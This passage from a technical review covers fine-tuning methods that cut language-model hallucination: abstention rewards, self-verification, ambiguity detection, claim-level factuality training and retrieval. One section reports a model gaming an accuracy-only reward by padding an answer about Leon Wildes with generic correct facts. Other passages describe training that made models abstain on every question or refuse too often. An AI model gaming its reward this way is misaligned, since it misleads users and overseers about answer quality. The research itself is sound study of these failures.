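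The test had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50 per cent could easily be off by 10 points. The untrained Qwen, which already had an "I don't know" option, scored 65 right and 27 wrong. The settings with negative rewards look no better than that, and possibly worse.

On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone produced no abstentions, because Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training and there was nothing to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore added supervised fine-tuning first, replacing a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35 per cent of the problems right and 26 per cent wrong, compared with 46 and 54 per cent for the original model. Replacing the answers to questions Granite had got wrong worked less well, with 21 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong. Jha and colleagues think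 this set contained too many abstentions, about 60 per cent, for the model to recover.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that three-outcome training can also collapse when the abstention reward is zero. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups makes the model more likely to abstain. Lowering the abstention reward does not help in these groups, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A group of eight wrong answers and two abstentions gives the same advantages whether the abstention reward is 0 or −0.9. In one of the paper's runs, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All its responses then received the same reward, so it stopped learning.

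KARL makes the reward depend on the whole group of answers. If at least one is right, the model could have answered correctly, so abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the example with three right answers out of ten, this matches the two-outcome reward, so it discourages "I don't know".

Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. For these questions, the model learns nothing from groups without a right answer, so they cannot push it towards abstaining. The second stage uses KARL's own reward for every question. When Gao and colleagues used the simple reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

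Each version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Natural Questions and then tested on other subjects. Each cell shows the percentages of questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly; it declined to answer the rest.

| Training | Natural Questions | Biomedicine | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 | 56 / 44 | 82 / 18 |
| Relabelling | 25 / 18 | 28 / 7 | 10 / 2 |
| Two outcomes | 56 / 44 | 66 / 34 | 82 / 18 |
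| Three outcomes (TruthRL) | 35 / 12 | 39 / 4 | 72 / 10 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 | 58 / 10 | 80 / 11 |

On Natural Questions, KARL removed most of the errors and still gave 4 more right answers per hundred than the untrained model. Two-outcome training raised right answers further, to 56 per cent, so practice on such questions helps a model produce facts it already has. Compared with the model given two-outcome training, KARL gave about 14 fewer right answers per hundred but also 27 fewer wrong ones.

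Whether KARL beats TruthRL depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On Natural Questions, KARL scores 26 and TruthRL 23 if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, TruthRL scores higher, at about 0 compared with −7 for KARL.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a smaller change to the three-outcome method. They point out that its break-even chance is always 50 per cent, and they adjust the advantage of each abstention by

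$$1 - 2\hat p ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the attempts that were not abstentions. In the example with three right and five wrong, $\hat p$ is 3/8, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from +0.23 to +0.48. On a question with six right and two wrong, it falls from −0.5 to −1.

Because this pushes abstentions in the direction they were already going, the small gains are not surprising. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR made better decisions about when to abstain on 17 of 31 test sets and had higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could well be due to chance.

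### Teaching the model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to test its answer before giving it. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example in steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*.
2. A stronger model writes a related question, for instance which well-known films that director made.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
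4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with an abstention.

The model then learns to write out the whole sequence itself. Some examples contain false answers. Better versions of the method keep those answers in the text but exclude them from the loss, so the model learns how to respond to a doubtful answer without learning to produce it.

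According to the paper's summary, errors fell by 9.7 to 53.3 per cent and recall by 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. Recall is the share of questions a model answers out of those it can answer correctly. Both fell further in the detailed results on TriviaQA, which cover eight models with 2 to 12 billion weights. When false answers were excluded from the loss, errors fell by between a third and three-quarters. Recall was 85 to 94 per cent, so the models withheld 6 to 15 per cent of the answers they would have got right.

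VeriFY still loses far fewer right answers than relabelling does. For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY reduced wrong answers from 22 to 10 per cent and right answers from 77 to 75 per cent. A relabelling method called knowledge probing reduced wrong answers further, to 7 per cent, but right answers fell to 64 per cent. VeriFY's disadvantage is that the model writes several extra steps before each reply.

### Does the habit carry over?

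Most of these methods work to some extent on new subjects, but the balance between caution and usefulness shifts. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama trained with the three-outcome reward gave four fewer right answers per hundred on Natural Questions and 17 fewer on biomedicine. It declined to answer 28 per cent of a set of reasoning puzzles, and its accuracy on them fell from 64 to 53 per cent, while the version trained with KARL scored 63. Wei and colleagues' own model did better on school mathematics, where right answers rose from 83 to 85 per cent.

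VeriFY trained its models on TriviaQA alone. After this training, Gemma 2 9B still gave about 81 per cent of the right answers it was capable of on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. After knowledge probing, it gave only 42 per cent.

Whether a fine-tuned model admits it doesn't know can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the subject. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When tested without that instruction, the model handled none of the unanswerable questions correctly. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to abstain should therefore probably keep the instruction in the chatbot's standing prompt.

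Training examples don't transfer well between models, since models differ in which questions they can answer correctly. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples made with Gemma 2 9B, it declined only 0.3 per cent of questions. With examples from a smaller model in its own family, it declined about 25 per cent.

There is less evidence about model size, but larger models also benefited, although they made fewer errors to begin with. With retrieved documents, TruthRL cut errors on CRAG from 45 to 22 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights and from 27 to 18 per cent for one with 32 billion. For Llama 3.3 70B, errors averaged over four test sets fell from 29 to 21 per cent, and right answers stayed at about 51 per cent.

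### When several people have the name

If a user asks about Michael Jordan and the model has learned a lot about both the basketball player and the professor, asking which one the user means is a better reply than "I don't know."

To choose between asking and abstaining, a model needs to know why its answers vary. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use a formula from earlier work that separates two causes:

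$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big] .$$

Here $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $C$ a possible clarification. The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the answers are. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, and the second is what would remain.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Georgia?" with Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half. The entropy of its answers is 1 bit, and it drops to zero once the user says "the country", so asking which Georgia the user means would help. But if the model is guessing at McClintick's birthday, its guesses stay just as scattered after the user adds "the plant pathologist", so it should say it does not know.

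A question such as "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" may have several unclear phrases. A method called ShaQ works out how much of the uncertainty comes from each one. It measures how much clarifying a phrase narrows the answers, then averages this over every combination of the other phrases being clarified or left unclear. A chatbot could then ask about the phrase that causes the most uncertainty.

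A model can also give varied answers to a question that is not ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, give the example "Where is the Colosseum?", which a model might answer with Rome, Italy or Europe. All three are true of the same building, so the chatbot has no reason to ask what the user means. The researchers call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under one reading. By this definition, "Is Michael Jordan American?" needs no clarification, because the answer is yes for both men.

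The ARCHIVE detector collects up to ten different answers from a language model. A second model labels each pair of answers as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated, and a small trained classifier uses the pattern of labels to detect ambiguity. If the question is ambiguous, many pairs conflict. If one answer is invented, it conflicts with all the others, but the others agree with each other, so the classifier can learn to ignore it.

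The test questions included 400 from AmbER, a set designed around entities that share a name. Judging by its published scores on factual questions without supporting documents, ARCHIVE caught about half of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the clear ones. APA, an earlier method that trains the language model itself to handle ambiguity, caught about 65 per cent but flagged about 45 per cent of the clear ones. These figures are all for Qwen2.5-14B.

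A third of the questions in that test were ambiguous. The share may be much lower in ordinary use, so false alarms would matter more. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were ambiguous, a chatbot would ask roughly 25 useful clarifying questions and 63 needless ones with ARCHIVE, compared with roughly 33 useful and 425 needless ones with APA.

### Training a model to ask

ARCHIVE and ShaQ only detect ambiguity, and neither changes the language model's weights. A developer could teach the model to ask by fine-tuning it on examples that pair ambiguous questions with a clarifying question and clear questions with a direct answer. The examples would need to include plenty of clear questions, some of them about people with common names, or the model might start asking for clarification all the time, just as models trained on relabelled data refuse too often.

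Reinforcement learning would need a fourth outcome for asking a clarifying question. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover conversations in which a model asks for more context or gives a partial answer. A training program could let a simulated user reply to the model's question, score the final answer and subtract a small penalty $c$ for the extra turn.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and the likeliest reading is the intended one with probability $p$. If the model can answer correctly once it knows who is meant, asking earns $1 - c$ and answering at once earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. Asking is therefore better when

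$$(1-p)(1+L) > c .$$

Suppose 95 per cent of users who mention Michael Jordan mean the basketball player, and the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for an extra turn. The left side is then 0.1, and the model should answer. If the penalty for a mistake is 9, as it might be when a clinic's chatbot looks up a patient by name, the left side is 0.5 and the model should ask. For casual questions, the model can often avoid the choice by answering about the more likely person and saying who that is.

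### The confident mix-up

These methods are hardest to apply when the model shows no doubt. Suppose a model answers a question about Barbara McClintick ten times and each time describes Barbara McClintock, the geneticist who won a Nobel Prize. Under a three-outcome reward, all ten answers get −1. None is better than average, so the training step doesn't change the model. KARL has the same problem because it can reward an abstention only if the model produces one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns nothing from groups of answers with identical rewards.

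Other methods filter these errors out. VeriFY keeps a wrong first answer in its training data only if the second answer disagrees with it, so mistakes the model repeats are left out. CRaFT relabels the errors the model is least certain about. ARCHIVE would find ten descriptions of the same woman, with no conflict between them.

Relabelling with an answer key includes confident errors, since it depends only on whether the answer was wrong. The model then has to apply what it learned to names it has not seen in training, and its internal activity during associated errors looks much like its activity during correct recall. That is probably why Cheang and colleagues' training had so much less effect on associated errors than on other errors.

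A supervised stage before reinforcement learning might help. If it made the model say "I don't know" about McClintick even once in ten attempts, that one response would have an advantage of +3, and the nine wrong answers −0.33. Jha and colleagues' random relabelling worked in roughly this way on mathematics problems. TruthRL is also somewhat encouraging, because it reduced errors even among answers that Llama gave with high confidence, although Wei and colleagues did not check how many of those were mix-ups.

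A model that barely distinguishes McClintick from McClintock may learn to decline questions about both. Training on the two names together, with "I don't know" for one and the right answer for the other, could teach it to use the last few letters to tell them apart. TruthRL, KARL, TIAR and VeriFY all used general factual questions, so their results don't show whether this would work. A developer could find out by training a model on many pairs of similar names, one famous and one obscure, and testing it on new pairs.

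## Can fine-tuning make the answers themselves more accurate?

A model trained to abstain makes fewer errors partly because it makes fewer claims. Other methods try to make the answers it does give more accurate. In one experiment, the average share of true claims in a small model's long answers rose from 45 to 68 per cent. These methods mostly work with facts the model has already stored, so they can do little to improve answers about people who were not in its training data.

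### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a training program can't simply mark it right or wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, dealt with this in four steps:

1. A Llama model wrote ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
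3. A checker scored every claim, and the average became the biography's score.
4. For each pair of biographies with different scores, the model learned to favour the better one.

They tried two checkers. One compared each claim with Wikipedia, and the other needed no source. In the second, GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, Llama answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 15 of the 20 answers agreed, the claim scored 0.75.

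The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For a better answer $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

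These are the average numbers of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2 7B:

| Version | Biographies: true / false | Medical answers: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| Trained with the Wikipedia check | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Trained with the consistency check | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

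Fine-tuning with the Wikipedia check removed more than half of the false claims in biographies and added true ones. None of the 59 people in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have made better use of what it had already learned about them. Fine-tuning with the consistency check removed about as many false claims, but also a few true ones. Human raters confirmed the improvement for an older model, Llama 1, trained with the Wikipedia check. They judged 85 per cent of the claims in its biographies to be true, up from 58 per cent.

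### Better sources, worse answers

It might seem simpler to train a model on more accurate biographies. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this by letting Llama 2 7B consult retrieved documents while it wrote the training examples. That raised the share of true claims in the examples from 39 to 55 per cent. They then trained the model on them and tested it without the documents:

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
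|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, its own best biographies over its own worst | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The model trained on the most accurate examples was the least accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because the documents contained facts the model had not already learned, so fine-tuning trained it to make claims it had no basis for. This explanation fits the tendency to guess that Becker and colleagues found later.

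Ordinary training for helpfulness also added errors. When Lin and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight version to give responses that a judge model rated as more helpful, each biography gained an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones.

FLAME, a fine-tuning method, first separates requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, the model learns from its own answers, which are scored separately for helpfulness and accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, FLAME reduced false claims per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and increased true ones from 24.6 to 25.9. GPT-4 rated the two versions about equally helpful. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the FLAME version wrote a short biography, while the ordinary version wrote a detailed one with many errors.

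### Seven true claims out of eight

If fine-tuning rewards the share of claims that are true, a model can raise its score by saying less. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 15 are true, and another makes 8, of which 7 are true. The second scores 87.5 per cent and the first 75 per cent, but the second gives the reader fewer than half as many true claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with three parts to prevent this:

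$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J .$$

- $F$ is the number of claims that web searches support, and $T$ is the total number of claims.
- $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not.
- $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and overall quality count.

With natural logarithms and without the judge's part, the two answers earn:

| Answer | Share true | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
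|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.714 | 0.742 | 0.992 |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.986 |

The longer answer scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.09. The judge's preference can also reverse the order. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the longer answer scores 0.814 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer, which is more than the 0.778 the shorter answer scores if the judge rejects it.

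Chen and colleagues first gave Llama 3.1 8B supervised training on its own most accurate answers and the reasoning that led to them. This shortened its answers from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5. They then used reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's.

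| Reward | Average share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

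Rewarding accuracy alone did not make the answers less detailed than the original model's, but the model learned another way to exploit the reward. In an early experiment, it answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The part of the reward for detail encouraged such padding, and the part from the judge reduced it. Chen and colleagues therefore chose a main model trained without a separate reward for detail.

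The share of supported claims in its biographies also rose, but only from 26 to 47 per cent, so most claims still failed the check. Unsupported claims are not always false, and no human raters checked the results.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different way to discourage short answers. It combines a truthfulness score with a checklist of facts that the answer should contain. If the checklist had 18 facts, including all the true claims in the two answers above, the longer answer would cover 83 per cent of the checklist and the shorter one 39 per cent. The checklist uses verified facts that the original model could already state, so it does not push the model to guess.

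### Leaving doubtful steps out of the answer

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful fact without repeating it to the user. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps.

To make the training examples, the researchers check the claims in each step against web searches. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that the searches support reaches a threshold, which worked best at 0.4 to 0.5. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, removing or softening anything that depends on unreliable steps. The fine-tuned model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

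| Model | Share supported, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |

The answers also became much shorter. Qwen3-14B's shrank by 61 per cent, although its reasoning hardly changed in length. Coverage fell by only one point because of how Luo and colleagues measure it. If an answer has $S$ supported claims, its coverage is

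$$\min(S/K,\,1),$$

where $K$ is the median number of supported claims in models' answers to that kind of question. If $K$ is 7, an answer with 15 true claims and one with 7 both have full coverage. Some of the missing text was probably filler or error, but this measure can also hide a large loss of correct detail.

They also tested Chen and colleagues' reward on Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage rose from 67.7 to 80.6 per cent, but the supported share barely changed, from 62.9 to 63.0 per cent. This suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. It does not refute the earlier gain of 23 points, because their starting model and tests differed from those in the 2025 study.

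### Has the model lost the fact, or never had it?

All these methods assume that the model has stored more correct facts than it normally produces. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to that fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. For example, they asked twice where Oasis first played, in different words, and twice which band first played at the Boardwalk.

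GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11 or 12 per cent even with it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed ones. But it could directly recall only 63 per cent of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85 per cent from the most-viewed ones.

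Some of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The passage also identifies the person or thing the question is about, which may help a model that would otherwise confuse it with something similar. Every fact came from Wikipedia, and the model may have stored nothing about someone less well documented, such as a plant pathologist with a staff page and a dozen papers.

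Fine-tuning can help a model recall facts it has already learned but struggles to retrieve, without teaching it anything new. More practice at recall won't supply a fact the model never learned. A developer has to add that fact, at the risk of interference, or let the model look it up.

### Practising recall

When Calderon and colleagues tested reasoning models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. This is surprising, because a question such as where Oasis first played does not need several steps of logic.

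In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning makes Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate. One is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 27.9 per cent with it. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2 per cent. Too much filler lowered accuracy again.

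The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With filler text, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king. When it first listed the kings in order, it correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Across 100 attempts at each question, related facts led the model to correct answers that filler alone did not.

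False facts in the reasoning make the final answer less accurate. The model answered correctly 41 per cent of the time when every fact it recalled was correct, but only 26 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions explain some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent.

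Gekhman and colleagues suggest training models to prefer such reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a suitable reward. A language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence, and the result is added to the reward for a correct final answer, so a lucky guess after false reasoning gets a smaller reward.

Rewarding only the final answer can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions and tested it on others:

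| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The model probably lacks most of those obscure facts, and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if every attempt is wrong. The model improved on the other tests, but its reasoning did not look noticeably better, and it often just reached the right answer sooner.

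### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

A model can give Einstein's correct birth date when asked for it, then a different date in an essay about his life. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measured such failures in 16 models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For each of 600 topics, the models answered five factual questions, first separately and then combined into one long request.

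Nearly all the models did better on the separate questions. In the combined requests, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3 per cent for the first fact to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. For about three-quarters of the facts, a model was either right in both formats or wrong in both, and most models were more often wrong in both.

Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next one was right 24 per cent of the time, while after four right answers in a row, the next one was right 57 per cent of the time. Some topics are easier than others, which would produce runs like these even if one answer had no effect on the next.

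Training on short questions may therefore not be enough for a chatbot that writes biographies or reports. A developer should test the same facts in both short questions and longer text. Users can easily check an important fact by asking about it separately, though a model that has stored the wrong fact will probably repeat it.

### Do reasoning models make more errors?

Some reasoning models released in late 2024 and 2025 made more factual errors than similar models without reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared two pairs on the same six tests of long answers:

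| Model | Reasoning | Average share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ gave more correct detail but also made more errors, while R1 gave less correct detail and made more errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that training aimed mainly at mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. Their results support this, because Llama learned to reason before answering and became more accurate when the reward included factual claims.

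Results from later models also suggest that reasoning is not the cause. Reasoning improved recall in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and more reasoning reduced errors in three of the four models that Hu and colleagues tested on similar scientists. How readily a model guesses also matters, since o4-mini guesses more readily than GPT-5-mini even though both are reasoning models. These comparisons all use short questions, so they don't show whether reasoning now makes long answers more accurate too.

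### Would this training catch the wrong person?

None of these studies measured entity confusion separately. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues sorted their questions by whether the answer was a named entity, but did not check whether a wrong answer belonged to a similar entity. The Nepalese king is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this confusion happens.

Whether claim-by-claim training would discourage the false biography of Barbara McClintick depends on the checker. A checker that used her own staff page would find no support for the Nobel Prize. One that searched the web might find pages about Barbara McClintock and, if it missed the difference in spelling, could accept the claim. The consistency check could make matters worse, because if the model answered "the Nobel Prize" all 20 times when asked what McClintick had won, the claim would get a perfect score and training would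 favour the biography that contained it.

Checking each claim separately, as FActScore does, can also miss answers that combine facts about different people with the same name. A developer who cares about such errors could use a score like D-FActScore as the reward instead.

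## Does looking facts up work better than fine-tuning?

A chatbot that has learned nothing about Barbara McClintick can still answer questions about her if a search adds her staff page to the prompt. In tests on new or little-known facts, this method, called retrieval grounding, has done much better than fine-tuning a model on the text of the same documents. The chatbot can still make errors, because the search may miss the right page or the model may misread or ignore it.

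### How a search finds the right passage

Systems differ in detail, but Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, describe a fairly typical one:

1. A program splits the documents into passages. Theirs were up to 1,000 tokens long and overlapped by 300, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next.
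2. An *embedding model*, a language model trained for searching, turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the program finds the 20 passages with the most similar vectors.
4. Another model reads the question together with each of these passages, and the program keeps the best four.
5. The program puts the four passages in front of the question, with an instruction to use nothing else, and the chatbot's model answers.

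The third step usually measures similarity by the dot product of the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $d$:

$$q \cdot d = \sum_i q_i d_i .$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two. If the question "Where does Barbara McClintick work?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and her staff page has (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. A page of parking rules with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48, or 0, so the program ranks the staff page higher.

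The first two steps happen in advance. If McClintick changes jobs, someone only has to edit her page and recompute its vectors. The chatbot's weights stay the same, so the update can't damage what it has already learned, as fine-tuning can.

### Tests on recent events

Events after a model's training ended make a good test, because the model can't already know about them. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about US events from August to November 2023. They gave three models the relevant Wikipedia text, either through a search or through further next-token training. They trained some models on ten paraphrases of each passage as well.

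| Model | No help | Trained on the text | Trained with paraphrases | Search | Search and training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Training on paraphrases helped, which suggests that a model needs training on several wordings of a fact before it can use it. But search alone still scored 19 to 31 points higher, and adding the training to search lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The gap was smaller on subjects covered in pretraining. Mistral answered 55.6 per cent of a set of anatomy questions correctly without fine-tuning or search, 57.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 68.1 per cent with search.

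The comparison by Yang and colleagues is newer but also uses older models. Their roughly 10,000 questions are about events of 2024, and each requires the model to combine several pieces of information. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25 per cent right.

| Model | No help | Trained on the text | Search | Trained on practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
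| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Here supervised fine-tuning on practice questions beat search by 13 to 16 points. This lead probably overstates how well fine-tuning taught the models new facts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the practice questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same passages, so the fine-tuned models had often practised on the facts in the test. They had also practised choosing among four options, whereas the models with search saw only three worked examples.

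Another reason for doubt is that Yang and colleagues trained only small add-on tables in the attention layers and a classifier that picked the option. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only attention weights, their model learned 1 per cent of the new facts. If the same limit applies here, much of the gain came from learning how such questions work, such as what wrong options tend to look like. This limit could also explain why training on plain text helped so little. Yang and colleagues did not test search and fine-tuning together.

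### Little-known people and places

The most relevant comparison for questions about someone like McClintick is *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), by Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi. They tested twelve models on short questions such as "In what city was Lisa Miller born?", many of them about obscure subjects. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the opening section of each subject's Wikipedia page.

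They first assumed an ideal search that always returns that opening section, then tried real search methods. These are the results on PopQA, one of their three question sets, with the best single method for the real search:

| Model | No help | Fine-tuned | Ideal search | Ideal search, fine-tuned | Real search | Real search, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% | 55.7% | 61.4% |
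| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 62.1% |

Even a real search scored roughly twice as high as the best fine-tuned model. Combining search with fine-tuning helped the smallest model most and made little difference to the others.

The 20-point gap between the ideal and the real search comes mainly from pages that the search failed to find. The real search ranked the right page first for 59.4 per cent of questions. Suppose Llama 3 gets 81.3 per cent right when it receives that page and, when it doesn't, only the 32.5 per cent it manages with no help. Its expected accuracy is then

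$$0.594 \times 81.3 + 0.406 \times 32.5 = 61.5 ,$$

which matches the measured figure. Giving the model three pages instead of one raised its accuracy to 66.7 per cent, because the right page was among the top three 81 per cent of the time. A fourth and fifth page added only about one more point.

The method of fine-tuning matters a lot if the model will also use search. The results in the table come from training small add-on tables of weights. When Soudani and colleagues instead trained all of StableLM2's weights on the same questions, its score without search rose slightly, to 25.7 per cent, but its score with the ideal search fell from 76.1 to 32.5 per cent. Training it to answer from memory had apparently made it much worse at using the text that search provided. They also report that a simpler change, repeating the most relevant sentence at the top of the prompt, worked better than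 any of their combinations of search and fine-tuning.

### The case against relying on search

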